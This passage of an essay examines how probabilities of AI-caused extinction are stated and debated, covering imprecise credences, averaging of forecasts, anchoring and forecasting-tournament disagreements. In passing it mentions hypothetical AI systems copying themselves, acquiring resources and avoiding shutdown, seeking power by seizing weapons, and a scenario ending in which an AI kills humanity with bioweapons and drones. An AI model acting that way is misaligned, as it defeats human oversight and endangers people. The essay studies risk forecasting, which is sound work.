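Numbers can lose their meaning as people pass them on. Before American forces raided Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan in 2011, the deputy director of the CIA put the chance that he was there at 60%, while other analysts said 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later described it as "a 55-45 situation", and by other accounts he thought of it as a coin flip. Someone who hears only "50-50" can't tell that the analysts disagreed.

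A listener can also know the number someone gave and still misunderstand her attitude. Lina Khan called herself an optimist when she put the chance of human extinction by AI at 15%. That is three times the AI researchers' median of 5%, so someone who heard only the number might think she was unusually worried, while someone who heard only "optimist" might think she considered the risk tiny. She may have meant that humanity will probably survive, which fits both the word and the number. Or she may not have thought about how bad a 15% chance of everyone dying would be. Listeners needed both the word and the number to see that her view needed clarifying. Friedman and colleagues likewise recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions rather than replacing the descriptions.

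A number also doesn't help if people are unclear about which event it describes. For example, Rees gave even odds that our present civilisation would survive, but some people cite this as the odds of existential catastrophe, which is a different event.

### Is "grave risk" ever the better answer?

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that words are too vague, since "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* replies that we probably are that uncertain about any unprecedented long-term risk. If so, "grave risk" may be as accurate as anyone can be without misleading people, whereas giving a number implies having some way to calculate it.

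The reply is right that a writer shouldn't pretend to know more than she does, but a vague phrase doesn't tell readers how uncertain she is. The members of Kent's board who took "serious possibility" to mean 20% or 80% each had specific odds in mind, not a range from 20% to 80%. A writer who can't narrow the risk further than 1% to 99% can state that range.

Even someone who gives that range is claiming some knowledge, because the range rules out everything below 1%. Some participants in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from any cause at 1 in 100,000 or less. A person who has no idea can't exclude those estimates, and so has no grounds for calling the risk "grave".

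Kent had a better suggestion, which was for analysts to reserve the word "possible", without a modifier such as "serious" or "distinct", for important events whose odds they could not estimate. Readers would then know to prepare for the event without thinking that anyone had worked out how likely it was. A critic who thinks that we have no basis for a probability of extinction by AI could use the word this way, but would have to use it rarely, because Kent expected readers to stop paying attention if they saw it too often.

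He also thought people should give odds whenever they have evidence for them. He wrote that it is possible for any horse in a ten-horse race to win, "even the one with three legs", but that the odds against that horse are overwhelming. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is much less likely than a nuclear war this century has made a similar comparison. She may not be able to name an exact figure, but she can say more than "possible" and tell people which figures she thinks are too high.

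## Is a single figure falsely precise, and would a range be better?

Someone who can rule out some figures for extinction risk but can't settle on one might prefer a range. Whether that helps depends on what people mean when they call an estimate falsely precise. Some mean that it has too many digits. A reader who sees "16.67%" may think the writer can distinguish it from 16.68%. The writer can fix this by giving "about one in six", as long as she rounds only at the end. If she multiplies three probabilities of 14%, she gets 0.27%, but if she first rounds each to 10%, she gets 0.1%.

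Others mean that the evidence doesn't support any single figure, however round. This complaint is more serious, because "about one in six" is as misleading as "16.67%" if the evidence fits anything from one in a thousand to one in two. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article about expert advice, reports that some experts hesitate even to say how uncertain they are, because they feel this "conveys more precision than is warranted".

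### A committee of credences

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger in the street who takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and asks how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Answers such as 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary, and a cleverer person with the same evidence would apparently do no better. Elga mentions a nuclear attack on an American city this century as a more realistic example.

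Many philosophers respond with imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. The philosopher Mark Kaplan calls the demand for a single number "the sin of false precision". The statistician Peter Walley thinks beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little information, and the philosopher James Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Both think even a perfect reasoner with the same evidence should avoid a single number.

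The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise credence in every claim, and together they hold all the opinions the evidence allows. If someone has seen a coin land heads in about half of a very large number of tosses, every member's credence in heads is about 50%. If she knows nothing about the coin's bias, the members' credences range from 0 to 100%. A single credence would be 50% in both cases, as in Alexander's coin examples.

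The members can also agree that one event is more likely than another even when the ranges for the two events overlap, and the ranges alone would not show this agreement. For example, they might put the risk of a nuclear war this century anywhere from 5% to 60%, and the risk of extinction from one anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, and still all agree that the war is more likely.

When new evidence arrives, each member revises her credence by the standard rule. If the range for some catastrophe is 0.1% to 20%, ten independent facts that are each twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't will move the range to between 51% and 99.6%. But a range of 0 to 100% never moves, because every figure in between still has some member who holds it after the revision. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A person who claims complete ignorance about extinction can therefore never learn anything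 about it, which is a good reason to leave out the most extreme opinions. She then has to decide where the range should begin and end, and choosing 0.1% over 0.05% as the bottom is as hard to justify as choosing a single figure.

A range also leaves people unsure what to do. Suppose a town puts the chance of a flood at 0.1% to 20%. The flood would cost it $100 million, and a barrier that would prevent all the damage costs $8 million. The barrier would save an expected $100,000 if the chance is 0.1% and $20 million if it is 20%, so the range doesn't settle whether to build it. Philosophers have considered several rules for such cases.

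| Rule | What the town should do |
|---|---|
| Permissive: do anything that at least one member thinks best | Build the barrier or don't |
| Cautious: judge each option by the member who expects least from it | Build it, and pay up to $20 million if necessary |
| Midpoint: use the middle of the range, 10.05% | Build it, and pay up to $10.05 million if necessary |

The cautious rule lets the most worried member decide how much the town spends on protection, and the midpoint rule returns the town to using a single number.

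### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for imprecise probabilities works. He imagines someone who cares only about money and whose credence that it will rain tomorrow is a range from 10% to 80%. He offers her two bets, one right after the other, and she knows both in advance.

| | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

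If her credence in rain were a precise number p, bet A would be worth 15(1 − p) − 10p dollars on average, or 15 − 25p, so she should take it if p is below 60%. Bet B would be worth 25p − 10, so she should take it if p is above 40%. Whatever p is, she should take at least one of the bets. But across her range of 10% to 80%, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. The permissive rule therefore allows her to refuse A and then B. Elga thinks this is plainly irrational, because she could have had $5 for certain by taking both.

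Elga thinks the alternatives are no better. Under the midpoint rule, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains should be worth exactly $45 to her. If the evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to justify that price. A second proposal is that refusing A should narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she then accepts B. By the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would have to make someone more confident of rain, even though she has learned nothing about the weather. A third proposal is that she must accept B simply because she refused A. Elga objects that B offers her the same gains and losses whatever she did earlier, so her earlier refusal can't change what she should do.

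But Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, pointed out that this argument does not defeat the cautious rule. A cautious person who has refused A will also refuse B, because one committee member expects B to lose money. If she has taken A, she will also take B, since the two together guarantee $5. She can foresee this, so she takes A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted the point. Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, also defended a rule that forbids refusing both bets.

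He added that a person who follows the cautious rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. A coin from a related puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how. Suppose Anna has a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, so it is worth $50. A friend has covered both faces and written "the Pinega is longer than the Mezen" on one and "the Mezen is longer than the Pinega" on the other, with the true sentence on the heads side. Anna has never heard of these Russian rivers, and her range for each sentence is 0 to 100%. Whichever sentence she sees facing up, the coin is heads only if that sentence is true, so her range for heads also becomes 0 to 100%. Under the cautious rule, her ticket is now worth nothing, and she would sell it for $1. If she expects someone to offer her $1, she should pay up to $49 not to look at the coin.

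Other philosophers deny that imprecise credences require the cautious rule. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) argues that Elga assumes too much about rational choice and that a rule may reasonably permit someone to refuse both bets. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts 2013) argues that imprecise credences escape the objection if we treat them as vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that imprecise beliefs may be reasonable even if nobody finds a good decision rule for them. A person who can't rank two very different careers will also have trouble making consistent choices, but we don't conclude that one career must be better.

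Even if Elga is right that credences should be precise, his argument gives no reason to prefer one in six to one in a thousand as a headline estimate. He says explicitly that the same evidence may permit several different precise credences.

### How firm is the number?

A person can also give a single number and say how firm it is. Suppose Maria has tested 1,000 light bulbs from a factory and found 100 faulty. Tom has tested none, but has a vague impression that cheap bulbs often fail. Both say there is a 10% chance that the next bulb will be faulty. They then test ten more bulbs, and five are faulty. Maria has now seen 105 faults in 1,010 bulbs, so she raises her estimate to 10.4%. If Tom gives his impression as much weight as a test of ten bulbs with one fault, he raises his estimate to 6 in 20, or 30%.

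Maria's 10% was more resilient than Tom's, so she could expect new evidence to change it less. Defenders of precise credences use resilience, an idea the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed, to explain how two people can give the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. They think Maria and Tom should make the same bet on the next bulb, but that Tom has more to gain from testing a few first.

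A forecaster might therefore write "10%, but after another month's work I would expect to be somewhere between 4% and 20%". Readers learn more from this than from 10% alone, and they still have a number to use in calculations. They can also check the range by asking her again after a month, whereas they can't check a probability of extinction. But she can't coherently expect the figure to rise on average. If she thinks a month's work will probably take it from 10% to 15%, with no chance of a fall, she should already have raised it.

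But a figure can be resilient without being well supported. AI experts in the 2022 tournament mostly kept to their answers through months of debate. They may have had good evidence or been stubborn, or there may have been little new evidence to find. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, offer a way to separate these explanations. They distinguish the probability that a statement is true from an analyst's confidence that she has a sound basis for that probability, and divide confidence into three components.

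| Component | An analyst can be more confident if |
|---|---|
| Reliability of available evidence | Her judgement depends on facts about the case more than on her starting assumptions |
| Range of reasonable opinion | Sensible people could defend only a narrow range of probabilities |
| Responsiveness to new information | Further study is unlikely to change her judgement much |

Analysts can think a claim very probable and still have low confidence in that judgement. In 2007, American analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian site called al-Kibar was a military facility. Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, told President Bush that it was surely part of a weapons programme, but he gave that judgement "low confidence" because the agency could not find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to attack. The site's reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so he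 lost little by waiting for more evidence.

President Obama had weaker evidence about bin Laden's suspected compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, while the deputy director, who remembered the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons, put it at 60%. But by spring 2011 the agency had run out of ways to learn more, and delay increased the risk that the occupants would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this change in responsiveness was decisive, because the other components had not changed since the autumn.

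People seem able to use these distinctions. In one experiment, each component influenced how 223 national security professionals judged proposed operations. In another, 1,000 people without special training could tell the components apart when they made political forecasts.

Confidence in any figure for extinction by AI is low if we judge it by the reliability of the evidence or the range of reasonable opinion. It is less clear whether confidence is low if we judge it by responsiveness, meaning how much the figure would change with more study. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that an analyst can be confident in this last sense about a very speculative question, such as whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030, because more study is unlikely to change her answer in time. So a forecaster who says her figure is firm should say whether that is because she has a lot of evidence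 or because she doesn't expect to find any.

### What an average hides

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views, one on which the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% and one on which it is 20%. Her credence is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20%, or 10.05%. Supporters of either view would reject this figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 20% estimate. If the 0.1% estimate fell to zero, her credence would fall only to 10%. If she gave the 20% view a tenth of her weight instead of half, her credence would fall to about 2%.

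Even so, 10.05% is the right number for a single choice based on expected value. Imagine 1,000 towns that can each buy the $8 million flood barrier. Half have a 0.1% chance of a flood and half have a 20% chance, but nobody knows which are which. Without barriers, about 100 will flood. Building barriers in all of them would cost $8 billion and prevent about $10 billion of damage. Each town should therefore pay up to $10.05 million for a barrier, just as it should if it knew its risk was 10.05%.

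The uncertain town differs from the well-informed one if it can find out more. Suppose a $1 million survey would reveal which view is right. Without the survey, the town builds the barrier and gains $2.05 million on average. With the survey, the town builds only if the risk is 20%, so it has a 50% chance of gaining $12 million. That is an average gain of $6 million, or $5 million after paying for the survey. A town that already knew its risk was 10.05% would waste the $1 million.

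The average can also mislead people about longer periods. If the two figures are yearly risks, a reader who treats 10.05% as constant will calculate a 35% chance of surviving ten years. The correct answer is 55%, the average of 99% under the low view and 11% under the high one. After ten safe years, the low view should have about 90% of the weight, and the risk for the next year should be about 2%. So people should be careful when converting an estimate for a century into a yearly risk.

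### Two ways to average

The geometric mean of 0.1% and 20% is 1.4%. But the corresponding probabilities of no catastrophe, 99.9% and 80%, have a geometric mean of 89.4%, and the two results are inconsistent because they don't add up to 100%. Forecasters therefore usually take the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% is 0.25 and 0.1% is about 0.001. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.0158, which is a probability of 1.56%.

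| Figures to combine | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 20% | 10.05% | 1.56% |
| 0.001% and 20% | 10% | 0.16% |
| One in a billion and 20% | 10% | 0.0016% |

*Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses the figures in the top row and argues for the ordinary average. The choice of method changes the answer by less than a factor of two in that row, but by a factor of more than 6,000 in the bottom row, because one extremely confident sceptic can outweigh everyone else in a geometric mean. That is a serious drawback for small risks, since hardly any argument is reliable enough to justify a probability of one in a billion. The ordinary average, however, is almost the same whether the sceptic has strong evidence for one in a billion or weak evidence for one in a thousand.

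As with reference classes, the geometric mean suits rough estimates of the same quantity, and the ordinary average suits rival views of which only one is right. The town faces rival views, so it would be wrong to refuse an $8 million barrier because the geometric mean of its odds is only 1.56%. Disagreement about AI also looks more like rival views, since the two sides in the tournament stayed far apart after months of discussion that should have removed many ordinary errors. But someone who uses the ordinary average still has to decide, without a formula, how much weight to give each side.

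### Ord's factor of three

An error bar on a length shows how far the measurement may be from the true length. Ord's meaning is less clear when he writes that each of his estimates could be a factor of three too high or too low, because a credence is not a measurement. He explains in *The Precipice* that his estimates are meant to be the credences humanity should hold, given its best evidence. So he may mean that an ideal reasoner with our evidence would give a figure within a factor of three of his. He may also mean that reasonable people could differ from him by that much, or that his own figure might move that far if he studied the subject longer. He can't mean that no evidence will ever move it further, because by the end of the period an estimate covers, the right credence will be 0 or 1.

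If the factor of three describes reasonable opinion, it is too narrow. The table compares Ord's ranges with the tournament's medians for extinction.

| Cause | Ord's range | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.3% to 30% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.03% to 0.3% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Three of the four medians are outside Ord's ranges, and individual answers varied far more than the medians. Part of the gap for AI may be because Ord includes catastrophes other than extinction and covers a longer period. But those differences should make his figure for nuclear war higher than the experts', and it is lower.

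A factor of three is easier to defend as a forecast of how far Ord's own view might move, since the AI experts' median changed only by a factor of two during the tournament. But people tend to be too sure of their judgements. Friedman analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty countries and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident.

The blogger titotal gives several reasons to expect much larger errors. One is that even good data cover only events far smaller than extinction. Researchers found a clear pattern in the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. When titotal extended this pattern to the whole human population, the estimated chance of extinction from an attack within 50 years was 3 in a billion. A slight bend in the curve could make that estimate 1,000 times lower, and the curve's slope had varied considerably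 over the decades.

Errors also build up when people multiply several guesses. If six small probabilities are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5, which is more than Ord allows. Common sense does little to limit the error. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is between ten thousand and a billion, but a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Deference to an influential writer's guess can also make estimates agree more than the evidence justifies. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

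Wider error bars don't necessarily make a risk less worrying. If someone starts with Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower by the same factor, the average of the two possibilities is higher than 1 in 1,000.

| Possible error either way | Low figure | High figure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.17% |
| Factor of 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
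| Factor of 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 5% |

The average rises because the high figure adds far more than the low figure takes away. A critic who wants error bars of a factor of 100 around Ord's 1 in 1,000 must therefore accept a credence of 5%, fifty times his, unless she thinks the low figure is much more likely than the high one. To keep her credence at 1 in 1,000, she has to give the low figure about 99% of the weight.

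Trying to be humble can lead people to a bad estimate. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows little about supervolcanoes. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption within 50 years, so he puts the chance of one at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Ed's ignorance was a good reason to consider a wide range of figures, but most of that range was far below 5%.

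## Does stating a number make disagreement easier to resolve?

Defenders often say that even a rough estimate is worth publishing because others can correct it. Ord thinks some writers avoid numbers so that nobody can hold them to a definite claim. "I'd love to be pinned down," he writes in *The Precipice* (reproduced on the quotation page *estimation*). He wants others to try to improve his figures, and he thinks intellectual progress depends on being open to refutation.

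Ord also thinks that people with different figures may disagree less than they seem to. He puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and imagines a sceptic who puts it at 1 in 100. Those are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, so the sceptic would reach Ord's figure after seeing evidence that is 11 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

Aird built his database for related reasons. In 2020 he guessed that most of his readers had seen figures from the informal Oxford survey of 2008, which he thought had influenced his own choice of career. He expected Ord's table to have the same influence for the next dozen years. He worried that people would anchor on these few numbers, staying too close to the first figure they saw, and then repeat each other's estimates. He hoped that if readers saw many estimates together, the anchors would pull in different directions and roughly cancel out.

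Aird acknowledged that many of the estimates were quick guesses, that it was often unclear what event the writer had in mind, and that people who publish estimates tend to be unusually worried about existential risk. This last problem undermines his hope that the anchors would cancel out, because most of them would pull readers towards higher estimates. His better safeguard was to offer readers a blank list of the questions so that they could write down their own answers before looking at anyone else's.

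### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents must present each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

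The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Each participant also had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

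The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
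| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main influence on the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Measured in odds, the concerned group's estimate was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and 210 times at the end. Little of even this small change came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

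Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each group could list most of the other's best arguments. The sceptics missed one, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. The sceptics had argued that many things must go wrong before humanity dies out, while a concerned participant argued that many things must go right for it to survive. These arguments have the same form, and which one people find more convincing depends on what they expect to happen by default.

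Another reader thought the result should embarrass the concerned group. He suggested that if a long argument fails to sway smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. His point has some force, but the organisers had chosen sceptics who still gave low figures after months of debate in 2022. Superforecasters who had never heard the arguments might have changed their estimates more.

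Experts in other fields are not easy to persuade either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Discussion can even create new differences. Before the Harvard event in March 2026, Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between people's estimates and how much they had already heard about the subject. Afterwards, those who had heard less gave higher estimates.

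### Looking for the source of the gap

A large disagreement about extinction could in principle come from a disagreement about the next few years. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 25% if AI systems learn to copy themselves by 2030 and 0.1% if they don't. One thinks AI systems are 90% likely to learn this by then and the other thinks they are 1% likely to, so their estimates of the risk are about 22.5% and 0.35%. In 2030 they will see what has happened and agree on the risk.

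The participants searched for a question like this, which forecasters call a crux. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas, made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them, and spent about an hour on each of the best four. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations of danger more than theoretical arguments, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

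Two sides don't necessarily disagree less just because one question could settle much of their disagreement, as the example of the two people waiting for 2030 shows. The institute suggests that they would. The participants could have found such a question but didn't, which is evidence that their disagreement is mostly about something else.

Arithmetic explains some of the failure, though. A sceptic at 0.1% can't coherently give herself more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or above, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% credence already accounts for her whole 0.1%. If the concerned group is right, the sceptics will have to change their minds by more than they now expect.

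The project ruled out several popular explanations for the disagreement. The groups didn't disagree much about whether powerful AI would arrive this century, and forecasts of its economic effects over the next few years made little difference to their views on extinction. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of mammoths and other large animals when humans arrived. After two months of discussion, they still disagreed about which reference class to use.

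### Conditional trees

The institute has also asked experts what would change their estimates. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk.

The expert first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. She then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would greatly change that probability. She chose one, described it in more detail, and gave a new estimate of extinction assuming it had happened. She repeated this for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, usually following a path of increasingly strong warning signs. A diagram of these events and estimates is called a conditional tree, a simple kind of Bayesian network.

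The researchers turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions with exact conditions. For example, an expert's worry about AI seeking power became a question about whether developers would have to disable an AI, at a cost of over $5 million, after it did something like seizing weapons or spreading copies of itself. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimates of the probability of extinction.

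McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by comparing each one with an imaginary oracle that reveals whether AI will cause extinction. A question is informative if its answer is expected to remove a large share of the uncertainty that the oracle would remove. A question about an event that would change everyone's mind but will almost certainly never happen therefore scores badly. Rosenberg and colleagues used the same measure and give two examples of questions that are 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle.

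| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the risk now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The logarithmic score, on which lower is better, gives percentages in this range. The concerned person expects a score of 0.562 if she forecasts now and 0.533 if she first sees whether the event happens. The oracle would reduce her score to zero, so learning whether the event happens is about 5% as informative as the oracle. The sceptic's expected score falls by about 9%, from 0.056 to 0.051.

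McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative to the superforecasters than any of the popular questions.

| Question | Share of the oracle's information |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems take away many people's rights, for instance by freezing their money or stopping them from voting? | 3.55% |
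| Do developers have to disable an AI that seeks power? | 1.59% |
| Most informative popular question: do researchers succeed at "superalignment"? | 0.28% |
| Popular question: do machines reach "human-machine intelligence parity"? | 0.14% |

Among questions that resolve in 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The parity question's low score supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that it did not measure anything important. The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, because nobody wrote their questions to be informative about extinction. It also rests on quick forecasts by only eight people.

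The experts and the superforecasters both found questions about actual harm informative, but the experts gave more weight to whether researchers had succeeded in making AI systems safe. Even the most informative question in the table, whether AI has already killed people on a large scale, would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. An answer that changes sceptics' minds only after such a disaster would come very late. Nobody yet knows whether people will change their estimates as they said they would, because the first questions don't resolve until 2030.

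Stating numbers in these projects helped participants locate their disagreement but did not resolve it. When one person says "20%" and another says "0.12%", they learn only that they disagree. Participants learned more when they also gave probabilities for other events and said how each event would affect their view. Ord's hope of being corrected is therefore more realistic if a headline estimate comes with a list of what would change it.

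### Published figures as anchors

People can also come to agree for bad reasons. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 45% when the wheel had landed on 65 and 25% when it had landed on 10.

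The psychologist Scott Plous tested whether seeing a number would shift people's estimates on a subject they cared about. *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes his surveys of more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987 about the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He asked some of them whether it was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%, before asking for their own estimates. A third group gave estimates without seeing a number. Compared with that group, people who had seen 1% gave lower estimates, and those who had seen 90% or 99% gave higher ones. People who knew or worried more about nuclear war seemed just as susceptible to the effect.

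Experience may not help much either. Plous reports a study in which estate agents toured a house and received a ten-page packet about it. Their average valuation was about $114,000 when the packet listed the house at $119,900, and about $129,000 when it listed the house at $149,900. Only one agent in ten named the listed price as one of the main influences on the valuation. *Fooling with facts* (2019) analysed 13,000 predictions made on an app and found that people who had predicted well in the past were still open to anchoring.

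There seems to be no anchoring experiment on existential catastrophe itself. Plous's surveys are the closest, but they asked about nuclear war, which need not cause extinction. The list of rare events in the 2022 survey of the public may have acted as an anchor, but the answer format also changed, so it is hard to tell.

It is also hard to tell when using someone else's figure is a mistake. A number from a wheel of fortune has no bearing on the United Nations, but Ord spent years studying existential risk, so a reader may sensibly move towards his estimate. People make a mistake when they count the same opinion several times. If twenty writers say "about 10%" after reading Ord, their agreement may contain little more information than his original figure. Plous recommends thinking of an equally extreme number in the other direction before making an estimate. Someone who has just read "one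 in six" could imagine a world where the risk is one in a million.

### The exchange of estimates in 2026

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% set off an exchange of this kind in September 2026. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) calls it a "bidding war over the doomsday odds", in which people cited Hinton at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. Gunitsky accepts such percentages if everyone understands that they express personal confidence, unlike lottery odds.

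One complaint is that the numbers mainly show which group a person belongs to. Shendruk describes naming one's P(doom) as a common habit in the AI industry. The adversarial collaboration gives the complaint some support, because one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. But Rosenberg and colleagues think people would probably follow their peers because they trust their peers' reasoning and would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Estimates would cluster by group whether people trusted their peers or wanted to fit in, so the clusters don't show that people choose a number to fit in.

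A more serious complaint is that people trust the numbers because of the speaker's job. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability publicly implies both expertise and evidence. When people hear "10%" from someone who leads safety research at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study infected populations and earlier outbreaks, but researchers have nothing comparable for extinction by AI. Gold accepts that technical people can use such numbers to compare and revise their beliefs. He objects to giving them to a public that will misunderstand their basis, and thinks people can warn of a danger without "a made-up probability".

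Gold is right that the public may not know how little the figure is based on. But if Hubinger had written only that AI could kill all humans, his job title would still have led many readers to take it as an expert's warning, and they would have known less about what he thought. Wright says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believes there is a nonzero chance that AI will wipe out humanity but has never known how to put an exact number on it. "Nonzero" covers both one in a billion and 90%, so nobody can tell from this whether Altman disagrees with Hubinger.

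Wright also reports the suspicion that the warnings are marketing. The computer scientist Cal Newport had accused Silicon Valley of "doom trolling", and Wright sees some truth in this because the warnings make the technology seem powerful and inevitable. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues were simply scared and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing". This is a fair response to the charge of insincerity, but it doesn't answer Gold, since a sincere guess can still seem better founded than it is.

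Harford points out that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation, and that only some predictions are meant to help anyone decide what to do. He doubts that the "ritual exchange" of P(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI.

In at least one case, a stated number did start a discussion. Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, says that a viral estimate led him to look up other people's. He also read an essay by Amodei about slowing AI development, then wrote down his own views so that he could check them in a year or two. But he hardly discussed the percentages. He praised Amodei for describing a plausible bad outcome, in which AI systems spread across the internet as persistent botnets, and said he worried more about what AI would do to the people who use it.

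People can also start discussing extinction risk without a number. In the summer of 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers, who had been more anxious about climate change, agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute and decided he should now think properly about the risk of extinction. Giving up a career is a bigger sacrifice than posting a percentage, so it is better evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right.

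Harford would rather have people discuss scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the future might go. He retells the strategist Kees van der Heijden's story about a mainframe computer maker that had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Its planners had not thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even a perfectly accurate forecast could have left the company with the wrong products.

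A story can give a sceptic something more specific to dispute than a number can. Scott Alexander helped to write the AI 2027 scenario, and Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the ending in which an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and then uses drones to hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines. A sceptic who thinks that killing everyone is too hard can say which part of this wouldn't work. But readers can't tell from a story how likely its author thinks it is, and the vivid details may make it seem more likely than it should. Someone who read only that ending might suppose that Alexander expects humanity to die out. According to Pinker, he puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, so he thinks people will probably survive it.

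## Do such numbers help in setting priorities?

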